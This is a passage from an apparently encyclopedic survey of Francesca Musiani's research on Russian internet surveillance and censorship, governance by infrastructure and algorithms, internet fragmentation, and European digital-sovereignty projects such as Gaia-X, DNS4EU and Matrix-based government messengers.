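Ermoshina and Musiani were already writing about Russia during NEXTLEAP. In *Migrating Servers, Elusive Users* (2017), they described how Russian users, publishers and service providers got round censorship. From 2018 they continued this work in ResisTIC, a project on digital coercion and resistance in Russia, funded by the French National Research Agency. Françoise Daucé, a French social scientist who specialises in Russia, also took part. In 2021 she and Musiani edited an issue of the journal *First Monday* on control and circumvention in the Russian internet.

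Bronnikova, Daucé and colleagues observe in *Circumventing the “Sovereignization” of the Russian Internet* that Russian users hardly noticed the internet's technical foundations in the 2000s, but began to in the early 2010s, when the government tightened its rules for the internet. Russia became a very good case for sociologists who studied these foundations, because people there had started arguing about them.

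### A market of black boxes

In *A market of black boxes* (2021), Ermoshina, Loveluck and Musiani study the companies that have to carry out the state's orders. Russia had more than 3,400 active internet providers, many of them small. The law requires them to install equipment for surveillance and for blocking websites, and each type of equipment has its own market.

The surveillance system, SORM, has covered telephones since 1995 and the internet since 1998. Providers store traffic on their own premises, and officers of the FSB, the security service, can search it from a terminal in their regional office. Under the "Yarovaya" laws of 2016, as amended in 2018, providers must keep metadata for three years and the content of messages and calls for 30 days.

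The provider pays for the SORM equipment. In public tenders, the three researchers found prices from about $1,400 for a university to $1.24 million for the telecoms company Rostelecom. The suppliers are close to the defence sector. For years an FSB terminal worked only with storage from the same manufacturer, so a provider had to buy whatever brand the local FSB office had chosen, such as Norsi-Trans in Nizhny Novgorod. The director of an association of small providers said colleagues had taken some of the boxes apart and estimated the gross margin at about 90 per cent.

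Many providers therefore did not buy their own SORM equipment, which cost far more than the $400 to $660 fine. Some shared a system or bought traffic that a larger provider had already put through SORM, and others waited for the FSB to call and then copied the data by hand. A press report suggested that SORM was missing or badly configured at 70 per cent of providers. The researchers counted 451 court cases in 2017, which led to 196 fines and 192 warnings. Providers also thought much of the stored traffic was useless because it was encrypted. The spread of encryption had made an expensive surveillance system less valuable to the people running it, which links Musiani and Ermoshina's work on encrypted messaging to their work on the Russian internet.

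Since 2012 internet providers have had to block the sites on a blacklist kept by Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, and at least eight public bodies can declare content illegal. Most of the companies that sell filters came from ordinary businesses such as billing software and parental controls. They compete hard, and some providers wrote their own filters. The state itself supplied Revizor, a device Roskomnadzor introduced in December 2016 to test whether providers are blocking the listed sites.

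Providers soon learned to get around Revizor. Some put it on a separate part of their network, blocked everything there and left their customers' connections nearly unfiltered. When Roskomnadzor tried to block Telegram in 2018 and took down many unrelated sites by mistake, one filter company sold a package that restored the popular ones without Revizor detecting it. Providers and others successfully contested in court only 46 of 33,533 blocking decisions between 2012 and 2017.

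Activists found a weakness in the blacklist. Many providers automatically blocked every IP address linked to a banned domain name. Maksim Moshkow, whose online library was on the list, added the Ministry of Justice's IP address to his own domain's records, and providers blocked the ministry. Others bought expired domains that were still on the list and did the same. The trick eventually helped the censors, because it led Roskomnadzor to clean up the list. The list contained 5,136 expired domains in April 2018 and only 204 by 13 May.

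Musiani, Ermoshina and Loveluck conclude that the Russian state did not control the internet through one coherent system. Its controls were partial and sometimes contradictory, and officials often enforced them arbitrarily. The researchers base this on 15 interviews, along with providers' forums, sales material, tenders and court data from 2017 to 2019. They say they needed experts to introduce them to the fairly closed community of providers, and that those they met were mainly small or medium-sized and active on the forums. SORM hurts such firms most, so their view that the whole system is corrupt should be read with some caution. The court and tender figures don't depend on the providers' opinions. The interviewees also disagreed about the economic damage, and some blamed higher prices more on the weak rouble than on the Yarovaya laws.

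The providers' optimism now looks misplaced. In 2019 a former technical director of an internet exchange in Saint Petersburg said that the government's laziness, corruption and lack of expertise would protect the Russian internet. But under a law passed that year, Roskomnadzor began to install its own filtering machines in providers' networks and run them remotely. This made the tricks that work on an inspection device much less useful, because the regulator now did the filtering itself. Roskomnadzor used the machines to slow down Twitter in March 2021, and a year later, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it blocked Facebook and Instagram.

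### The book on digital authoritarianism

Daucé, Loveluck and Musiani edited a book on the period from 2012, when Russia introduced its internet blacklist, to 2022, when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Presses des Mines published it in French in 2023 as *Genèse d'un autoritarisme numérique*, and MIT Press published the English edition, *Digital Authoritarianism in the Making*, in October 2025. The book describes digital authoritarianism as developing gradually and meeting resistance along the way.

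The contributors examine this in particular places where people exercised or contested control. Valéry Kossov asks whether Russians could fight the clampdown in court. The second chapter is the study of providers, and the third is about Yandex.News, which selected headlines for its readers. Control of such a service can matter as much as blocking, because readers may never notice missing stories.

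The chapter on providers describes many gaps in control, but these gaps are compatible with authoritarianism. Patchy enforcement gave providers room to manoeuvre in the 2010s, but a provider that can't afford to follow every rule is always breaking one, and an official can decide at any time to punish it.

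## Infrastructure, algorithms and digital sovereignty: from the books with Laura DeNardis to current projects

The American scholar Laura DeNardis, whose view of architecture Musiani had adopted by 2015, became one of her regular co-authors. In 2012 DeNardis described a "turn to infrastructure" in internet governance, in which governments and companies use the internet's technical components to exercise power. A 2013 workshop at Georgetown University, where Musiani had her fellowship, developed the idea, as Levinson and Cogburn recall in *The Next "Turn" in Internet Infrastructure Governance* (2016).

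That chapter closes *The Turn to Infrastructure in Internet Governance* (2016), which Musiani and DeNardis edited with Derrick Cogburn and Nanette Levinson, two scholars at American University in Washington. The book's subjects include internet shutdowns, copyright enforcement and the American surveillance programme PRISM. The same four edited *Researching Internet Governance* (MIT Press, 2020), which covers the field's methods and frameworks.

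In 2025 Musiani, DeNardis and Levinson published *Geopolitics at the Internet's Core* with Fiona Alexander. The book is about the Internet Protocol, the specification for addressing data and routing it to its destination, and identifies eight ways of exercising power through the protocol. The disputes it covers include Ukraine's request that Russia be cut off from the internet, according to American University's *Nanette Levinson, Geopolitics at the Internet's Core* (2025).

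### Governance by infrastructure

In *Governance by Infrastructure*, the opening chapter of the 2016 volume, DeNardis and Musiani distinguish governance of the internet's infrastructure from governance by infrastructure. People have always had to govern the infrastructure to keep it stable, for example by allocating names and addresses. Governance by infrastructure means using names, addresses or protocols for political or economic purposes they were not designed for.

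Musiani's chapter in the volume is about alternatives to the domain name system (DNS). When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks it up in the records of the organisations that manage domain names. The system exists to help people find websites, but a government can also use it to try to stop copyright infringement. It can seize a domain by having its record changed, which sends visitors to a different page even though the site's own server is still running.

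In an earlier conference paper on the same case, Musiani pointed out that such a seizure redirects visitors away from the entire site, including any lawful content. She then examined a proposal for a peer-to-peer DNS, in which users' machines would hold an alternative registry so that a seized site would stay reachable. Earlier projects such as OpenNIC had only added options to those of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS. This proposal would have taken over ICANN's role, so Musiani titled her 2016 chapter "Alternative Technologies as Alternative Institutions".

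A domain name is useful because it leads everyone to the same place, but with the proposal's two registries it might not. Someone would also have to settle disputes over who owns a name, which institutions like ICANN exist to do.

### Does every technical arrangement govern?

Musiani argued that Wuala's sign-up form governs. If it does, it is hard to think of a technical arrangement that doesn't, and the word "governance" may become too broad to be useful. Michel van Eeten and Milton Mueller asked in 2013 where the governance in internet governance was, and Musiani (2019) quoted their question in her slides for a talk in Avignon. Jeanette Hofmann, Christian Katzenbach and Kirsten Gollatz also discussed the problem in 2017.

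Katzenbach had edited a journal issue with Musiani and Dmitry Epstein the year before. In *Doing internet governance* (2016), the three gave the STS answer, which is to reconsider what "internet" and "governance" mean. They wanted researchers to study everyday practices, controversies and infrastructures alongside institutions. Musiani later explained that the word is "governance" rather than "government" because developers, companies and civil society also make rules for the internet.

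This is a good reason to widen the list of who governs, but it doesn't settle which of their actions count as governing. Musiani's 2021 chapter on algorithms offers a narrower definition, from the legal scholar Karen Yeung: intentional attempts to manage risk or change behaviour to reach a set goal. A domain seizure clearly qualifies. So does the password in Wuala, because Wuala's developers meant it to change who was responsible for users' files. The definition leaves out unintended harm, such as bias that a program picks up from its data, although STS researchers care a lot about such harm.

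The 2016 definition of governance by infrastructure also requires somebody to be using the infrastructure for a purpose. Musiani has since co-edited a special issue of *First Monday*, *Governance by infrastructure* (2024), in which Stiefel, Currie and colleagues use a looser version and look at how infrastructures govern people "by their very design". The requirement of a purpose makes the 2016 definition easier to defend against the objection.

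Samuele Fratini of the University of Padova finds that the first turn to infrastructure led researchers to study the internet's material "control points", while geopolitical competition has now renewed interest in how people imagine, contest and reappropriate the infrastructure.

### Governance by algorithms

In May 2013 Musiani attended "Governing Algorithms", a conference at New York University. The title was deliberately ambiguous and could mean either that governments regulate algorithms or that algorithms regulate people. She took up the second meaning in *Governance by algorithms* (2013), a short article about search engines and shopping recommendations.

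Google decides which pages people see first. Musiani lists several criteria for this ranking, including how many other pages cite a page, how many people visit it and whether its topic is attracting attention. She attributes all of them to PageRank, although strictly speaking PageRank is only the part of Google's system that scores links. Following the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, she adds that users contribute to the ranking, because the search engine uses their links and citations to determine which pages matter.

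Amazon's algorithm compares items rather than customers. It finds items similar to each one a person has bought and combines them into a list of recommendations. Musiani sees this as automating something very social, the advice that readers used to get from friends, librarians and booksellers. Amazon keeps the details of the algorithm secret.

She describes a double automation in which computers analyse more data than people could, and the results are then used to automate decisions. This makes it harder to say who is responsible. In 2013 she mostly raised questions about this, many of them taken from a conference paper by Solon Barocas and colleagues. The questions included whether legal reasoning should extend to writing code, whether algorithms could be regulated at all, and what it would mean to resist them.

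*Governanza algoritmica* (2021), her Italian textbook chapter published as *Governance algoritmica*, adds content moderation and predictive policing, two cases with more serious consequences.

Social media companies use automated systems to find hate speech, disinformation and copyright infringement. Musiani stresses that most of these systems only select suspicious posts for human moderators to examine. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators at the time and YouTube 10,000. YouTube's Content ID, which can block copyrighted material, also blocks a lot of legitimate content, and the company has not been transparent about appeals. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft share a database of terrorist material that nobody outside the companies can inspect. Platforms can therefore remove lawful speech without outsiders being able to check how often.

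The policing example is PredPol, an American program that estimates where crimes are likely to recur soon. Its model comes from seismology and predicts aftershocks much better than first earthquakes. Musiani, drawing on the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid, objects that a program focused on repetition will always recommend more surveillance of the same places and ignore the social and historical background of the crime. Police officers still decide whether to act on the recommendations, but she expected automation to increase considerably.

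Musiani argues that the people who develop, produce and maintain algorithms hold the power, rather than the algorithms themselves as independent forces governing the world from outside. She thinks public debate should focus on the values and interests these people build in. In practice, it is difficult to find the person responsible, because police forces and private companies often share the work under arrangements the public can't see. The authorities argue that openness would help criminals, but secrecy also makes it very hard to find out whether the software reinforces discrimination.

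The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. Musiani thinks this protection is weakening because users know so much less than the companies that profile them. The word "solely" also weakens it, since a company can have an employee approve what the software recommends. She wants algorithms to assist human decisions, not replace them, but a moderator with only seconds to judge each post may mainly be assisting the algorithm.

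She lists further rules under discussion, including a right to object to profiling, compulsory human intervention and a ban on discriminatory algorithms. She has reservations about transparency, because full transparency is often impossible or undesirable and publishing code doesn't by itself make a system fair. But automation can sometimes expose a rule that was previously hidden. When an agency puts its assumptions about unemployment or creditworthiness into a score, critics have something definite to examine and dispute.

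### Remarks on AI

Musiani's 2025 remarks on AI appear in discussions of digital sovereignty, the claim of a state, community or group of users to control the digital systems and data it depends on. In a 2022 talk in Vienna, *Can digital sovereignty be infrastructured*, she had predicted that the spread of AI and connected devices would make the concept more relevant.

In *Reassessing “infrastructuring digital sovereignty”* (2025), Musiani observed that people increasingly connect sovereignty with AI. She cited the AI Act as one example of the EU favouring regulation, while its industrial strategy seemed unable to produce companies on the American or Chinese scale. In an interview that year about the European cloud project Gaia-X, she named public funding for European alternatives in "cloud, AI and data" as one way to limit outside influence. These remarks are mainly about who supplies and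 controls AI, rather than what it can do.

### Is the internet breaking up?

Governments that want more control over their part of the internet may make it harder for that part to work with the rest. The European Parliament's science and technology panel commissioned a study of this problem from Clément Perarnaud, Julien Rossi, Musiani and Lucien Castex. They interviewed experts, held a workshop in February 2022 and published *'Splinternets'* (2022) that July. A working group of the CIS's research network supported the project, according to the centre's page on the study.

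They start from the fact that the internet has always consisted of separate networks. It feels like a single network because these networks share open standards and a common naming system. Complete disconnection is therefore only the extreme form of fragmentation, and experts disagree about whether it is a real risk. Partial fragmentation already exists for technical, commercial and political reasons.

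One technical cause is what engineers call ossification. Network operators install equipment, such as firewalls, that recognises only familiar protocols, so new ones have trouble getting through. A commercial cause is the growth of a few very large companies, which can impose a technology without waiting for standards bodies to agree. This concentration also makes the internet less resilient. In 2021 a failure at one content delivery company, Fastly, took down many websites, including the British government's. The political cause is states trying to align the network with their borders, as Russia and China have done.

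The study's most useful finding is that some of the EU's own laws and projects work against the open, unfragmented internet it promises. The Commission's proposal for a cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, covered the DNS root servers, which direct resolvers to the right part of the naming system. Twelve organisations, ten of them outside the EU, run these servers free of charge. ICANN warned that the organisations might no longer be able to provide this voluntary service. Two of them, RIPE NCC and the Internet Systems Consortium, warned that other governments might respond with rules of their own, and the Consortium feared that conflicting rules could break up the system. The final directive left the root servers out.

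The study makes a similar point about the AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. Providers outside Europe would have to comply with the Act or keep their products out of the European market, so people inside and outside the EU might end up with different services. Perarnaud and his co-authors also reported concerns that the Act would leave much of the protection of fundamental rights to technical standards bodies.

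They compared four strategies for the EU. The first three were to keep its current mixture of policies, embrace fragmentation, or fight it consistently. Embracing it might mean routing European traffic only through European territory. Fighting it would mean revising many policies, including the GDPR's limits on sending personal data abroad, which protect people's rights. They therefore developed a fourth, based on human rights law. Access to a single internet would follow from rights such as freedom of information, and a government could restrict it only when doing so was "necessary in a democratic society", a test used by the European Court of Human Rights.

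The authors disclosed that they all favour a united internet in principle. Their fourth strategy is still more than a compromise, because it gives legislators a way to distinguish data protection from censorship when both divide the network. One weakness is that courts judge restrictions one at a time, so a series of measures that each seem proportionate could add up to a great deal of fragmentation.

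The four turned the study into a French book, *L’avenir d’Internet : unité ou fragmentation ?*, in 2024. In his review, *L’avenir d’Internet*, Bortzmeyer (2024) recommended it for taking the definition of fragmentation seriously when others use the word as a political weapon. He reported that the four see forces pulling the internet apart but conclude that it has not fragmented. They had thanked him among other experts in 2022, but he found it impossible to believe the book's figure that ten companies answer half of the world's DNS queries, because public resolvers handle only a minority of queries and usage varies by country. He traced the number to an article that gave no source for it.

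### Infrastructuring digital sovereignty

Musiani published "Infrastructuring digital sovereignty" in the journal *Information, Communication & Society* in 2022. "Infrastructuring" refers to her proposed method, which is to study what people do when they try to achieve sovereignty, rather than how politicians talk about it or lawyers define it. She looks at which systems people build, which existing ones they repurpose, and who resists.

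This approach suits the study of digital sovereignty because many different groups use the term. China and later Russia were the first to claim digital sovereignty, and European governments then adopted the language. Indigenous nations and the province of Quebec have also claimed it, and some activists want users to have control instead of any state. Musiani notes that governments can use sovereignty to justify tighter central control, and that democracies have taken an interest in surveillance tools similar to those of the regimes they oppose. Examining the systems lets a researcher see whether governments that use the same term, or governments that oppose each other, are building the same thing.

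### Gaia-X and DNS4EU

Gaia-X began in 2020 as a European answer to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate cloud computing. In her interview for *Gaia-X* (2025), Musiani explained that it is a set of services from different providers rather than a single cloud. The services are linked by open standards and common rules, under a non-profit association in Belgium. The design is supposed to stop any one company from becoming too powerful. In principle, it also avoids the objection she raised in 2015, that a large centralised European cloud would only move the servers.

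Foreign companies can join Gaia-X if they accept its rules, and the participation of Microsoft, Google and Palantir caused controversy. Musiani mentioned safeguards such as independent audits and limits on their voting power. In her March 2025 reassessment, she reported criticism that Gaia-X was bureaucratic and had not got beyond the concept stage. Even Thales, a major European technology company, had turned to partnerships with Google and Microsoft.

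More than 180 "data spaces" are associated with Gaia-X's move into implementation in 2025. These let organisations in one sector exchange data, as Catena-X does for carmakers. But coordination is slow because the participants want different things, and Musiani called the project "fragile". *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2025) applies her concept of infrastructuring to Gaia-X and concludes that the project changed its approach when it confronted the dominant providers, and now pursues sovereignty mainly through "compliance by design". That could give customers better protection, but it wouldn't make Europe much less dependent on American clouds.

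DNS4EU is a European DNS resolver. Many people use the resolver of their internet provider or of an American company such as Google. Whoever runs a resolver can see which sites its users look up and block some of them. The EU's call for proposals required "lawful filtering" under European and national law, which the 2022 study listed among the measures that might contribute to fragmentation. Musiani also reported the criticism that DNS4EU could concentrate too many core functions in one place, while its promoters promised better cybersecurity.

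The European resolver opened to the public in June 2025, although Musiani had written that March that the initiative had "for a time" aimed to support one, which suggests it had ended. The resolver launched with filtered and unfiltered versions. The unfiltered version answers part of the criticism, as long as people remain free to choose it or another resolver.

The Commission has since widened its ambitions with the European Technological Sovereignty Package, presented on 3 June 2026, which covers semiconductors, AI, cloud and open source. RIPE Labs' *Sustaining the Commons in an Age of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) welcomes sovereignty that builds capacity and gives people real choices, but warns against attempts to control the common layer that keeps the global internet working. Gaia-X has had trouble building capacity and offering real choices, and critics of DNS4EU fear attempts to control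 the common layer.

### Federated protocols become state policy

In May 2026 Musiani returned to encrypted messaging with *The Politics of Federated Protocols*, a 12-page commentary in *The Politics of Open Infrastructures*, edited by Katja Mayer, Astrid Mager and Renée Ridgway. She writes about governments adopting Matrix, the federated messaging system whose developers she and Ermoshina had interviewed. The French civil service's messenger, Tchap, and the German armed forces' app, BwMessenger, both use Matrix.

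The attraction for a government is that it can run its own servers and still use software that others help to develop. Ermoshina, who is studying the same change, adds in *A federated sovereignty* (2025) that the political crisis in the United States is eroding trust in WhatsApp and even Signal, however strong their encryption.

Musiani is interested in what happens to secure messengers when states adopt them. Developers often designed these tools with activists and journalists in mind, who may need to stay anonymous, hide their contacts and have messages disappear. A ministry, however, needs to know who its users are and may have to archive what they write. An official who deletes a conversation might be protecting a source or destroying a public record. She concludes that states can adopt alternative technologies, but that there are limits to how far they can preserve the original ideals.

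Governments also have to get used to a different way of making decisions. *The Hidden Layer* (Roegies, 2026) contrasts the contracts policymakers know, in which a supplier agrees to make a change, with open protocols, which change when a community coordinates and enough people adopt a proposal. A ministry that replaces an American supplier with Matrix gains independence from that company but can't order changes to the protocol. It would have to take part in the community and probably help pay for it.

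### DIGISOV and ClaimSov

Musiani's unit co-leads two projects that put the 2022 research programme into practice. DIGISOV (2024–2027), funded by the French National Research Agency, compares Europe, China and Russia. Its main hypothesis is that governments both regulate digital services and promote their own models abroad, and that regimes compete with and copy one another. The researchers want to trace how laws, technologies and ideas travel between them.

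ClaimSov (2025–2028) is funded through the eighth call of the Open Research Area, a scheme for international social science projects. It covers the EU (with France and Germany as national cases), the United States, Canada, Russia and China. Its team is comparing what governments and others say about sovereignty with the policies and infrastructures they produce, and aims to classify both. North America is a useful addition because, as Musiani observes, the United States criticises other countries' digital protectionism while subsidising its own chip industry and restricting Huawei.

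Musiani described both projects as "nascent" in March 2025, when she outlined questions and plans for fieldwork but no findings. Besides Gaia-X and DNS4EU, she proposed to look at Kenya, Vietnam and Singapore, where Chinese and European infrastructure programmes compete. She also wants to study how Russia replaces equipment after foreign suppliers leave, and how its companies export the filtering and interception devices that she, Ermoshina and Loveluck studied on the domestic market. Interviewing Russian providers, as the earlier team did, will be much harder during the war.
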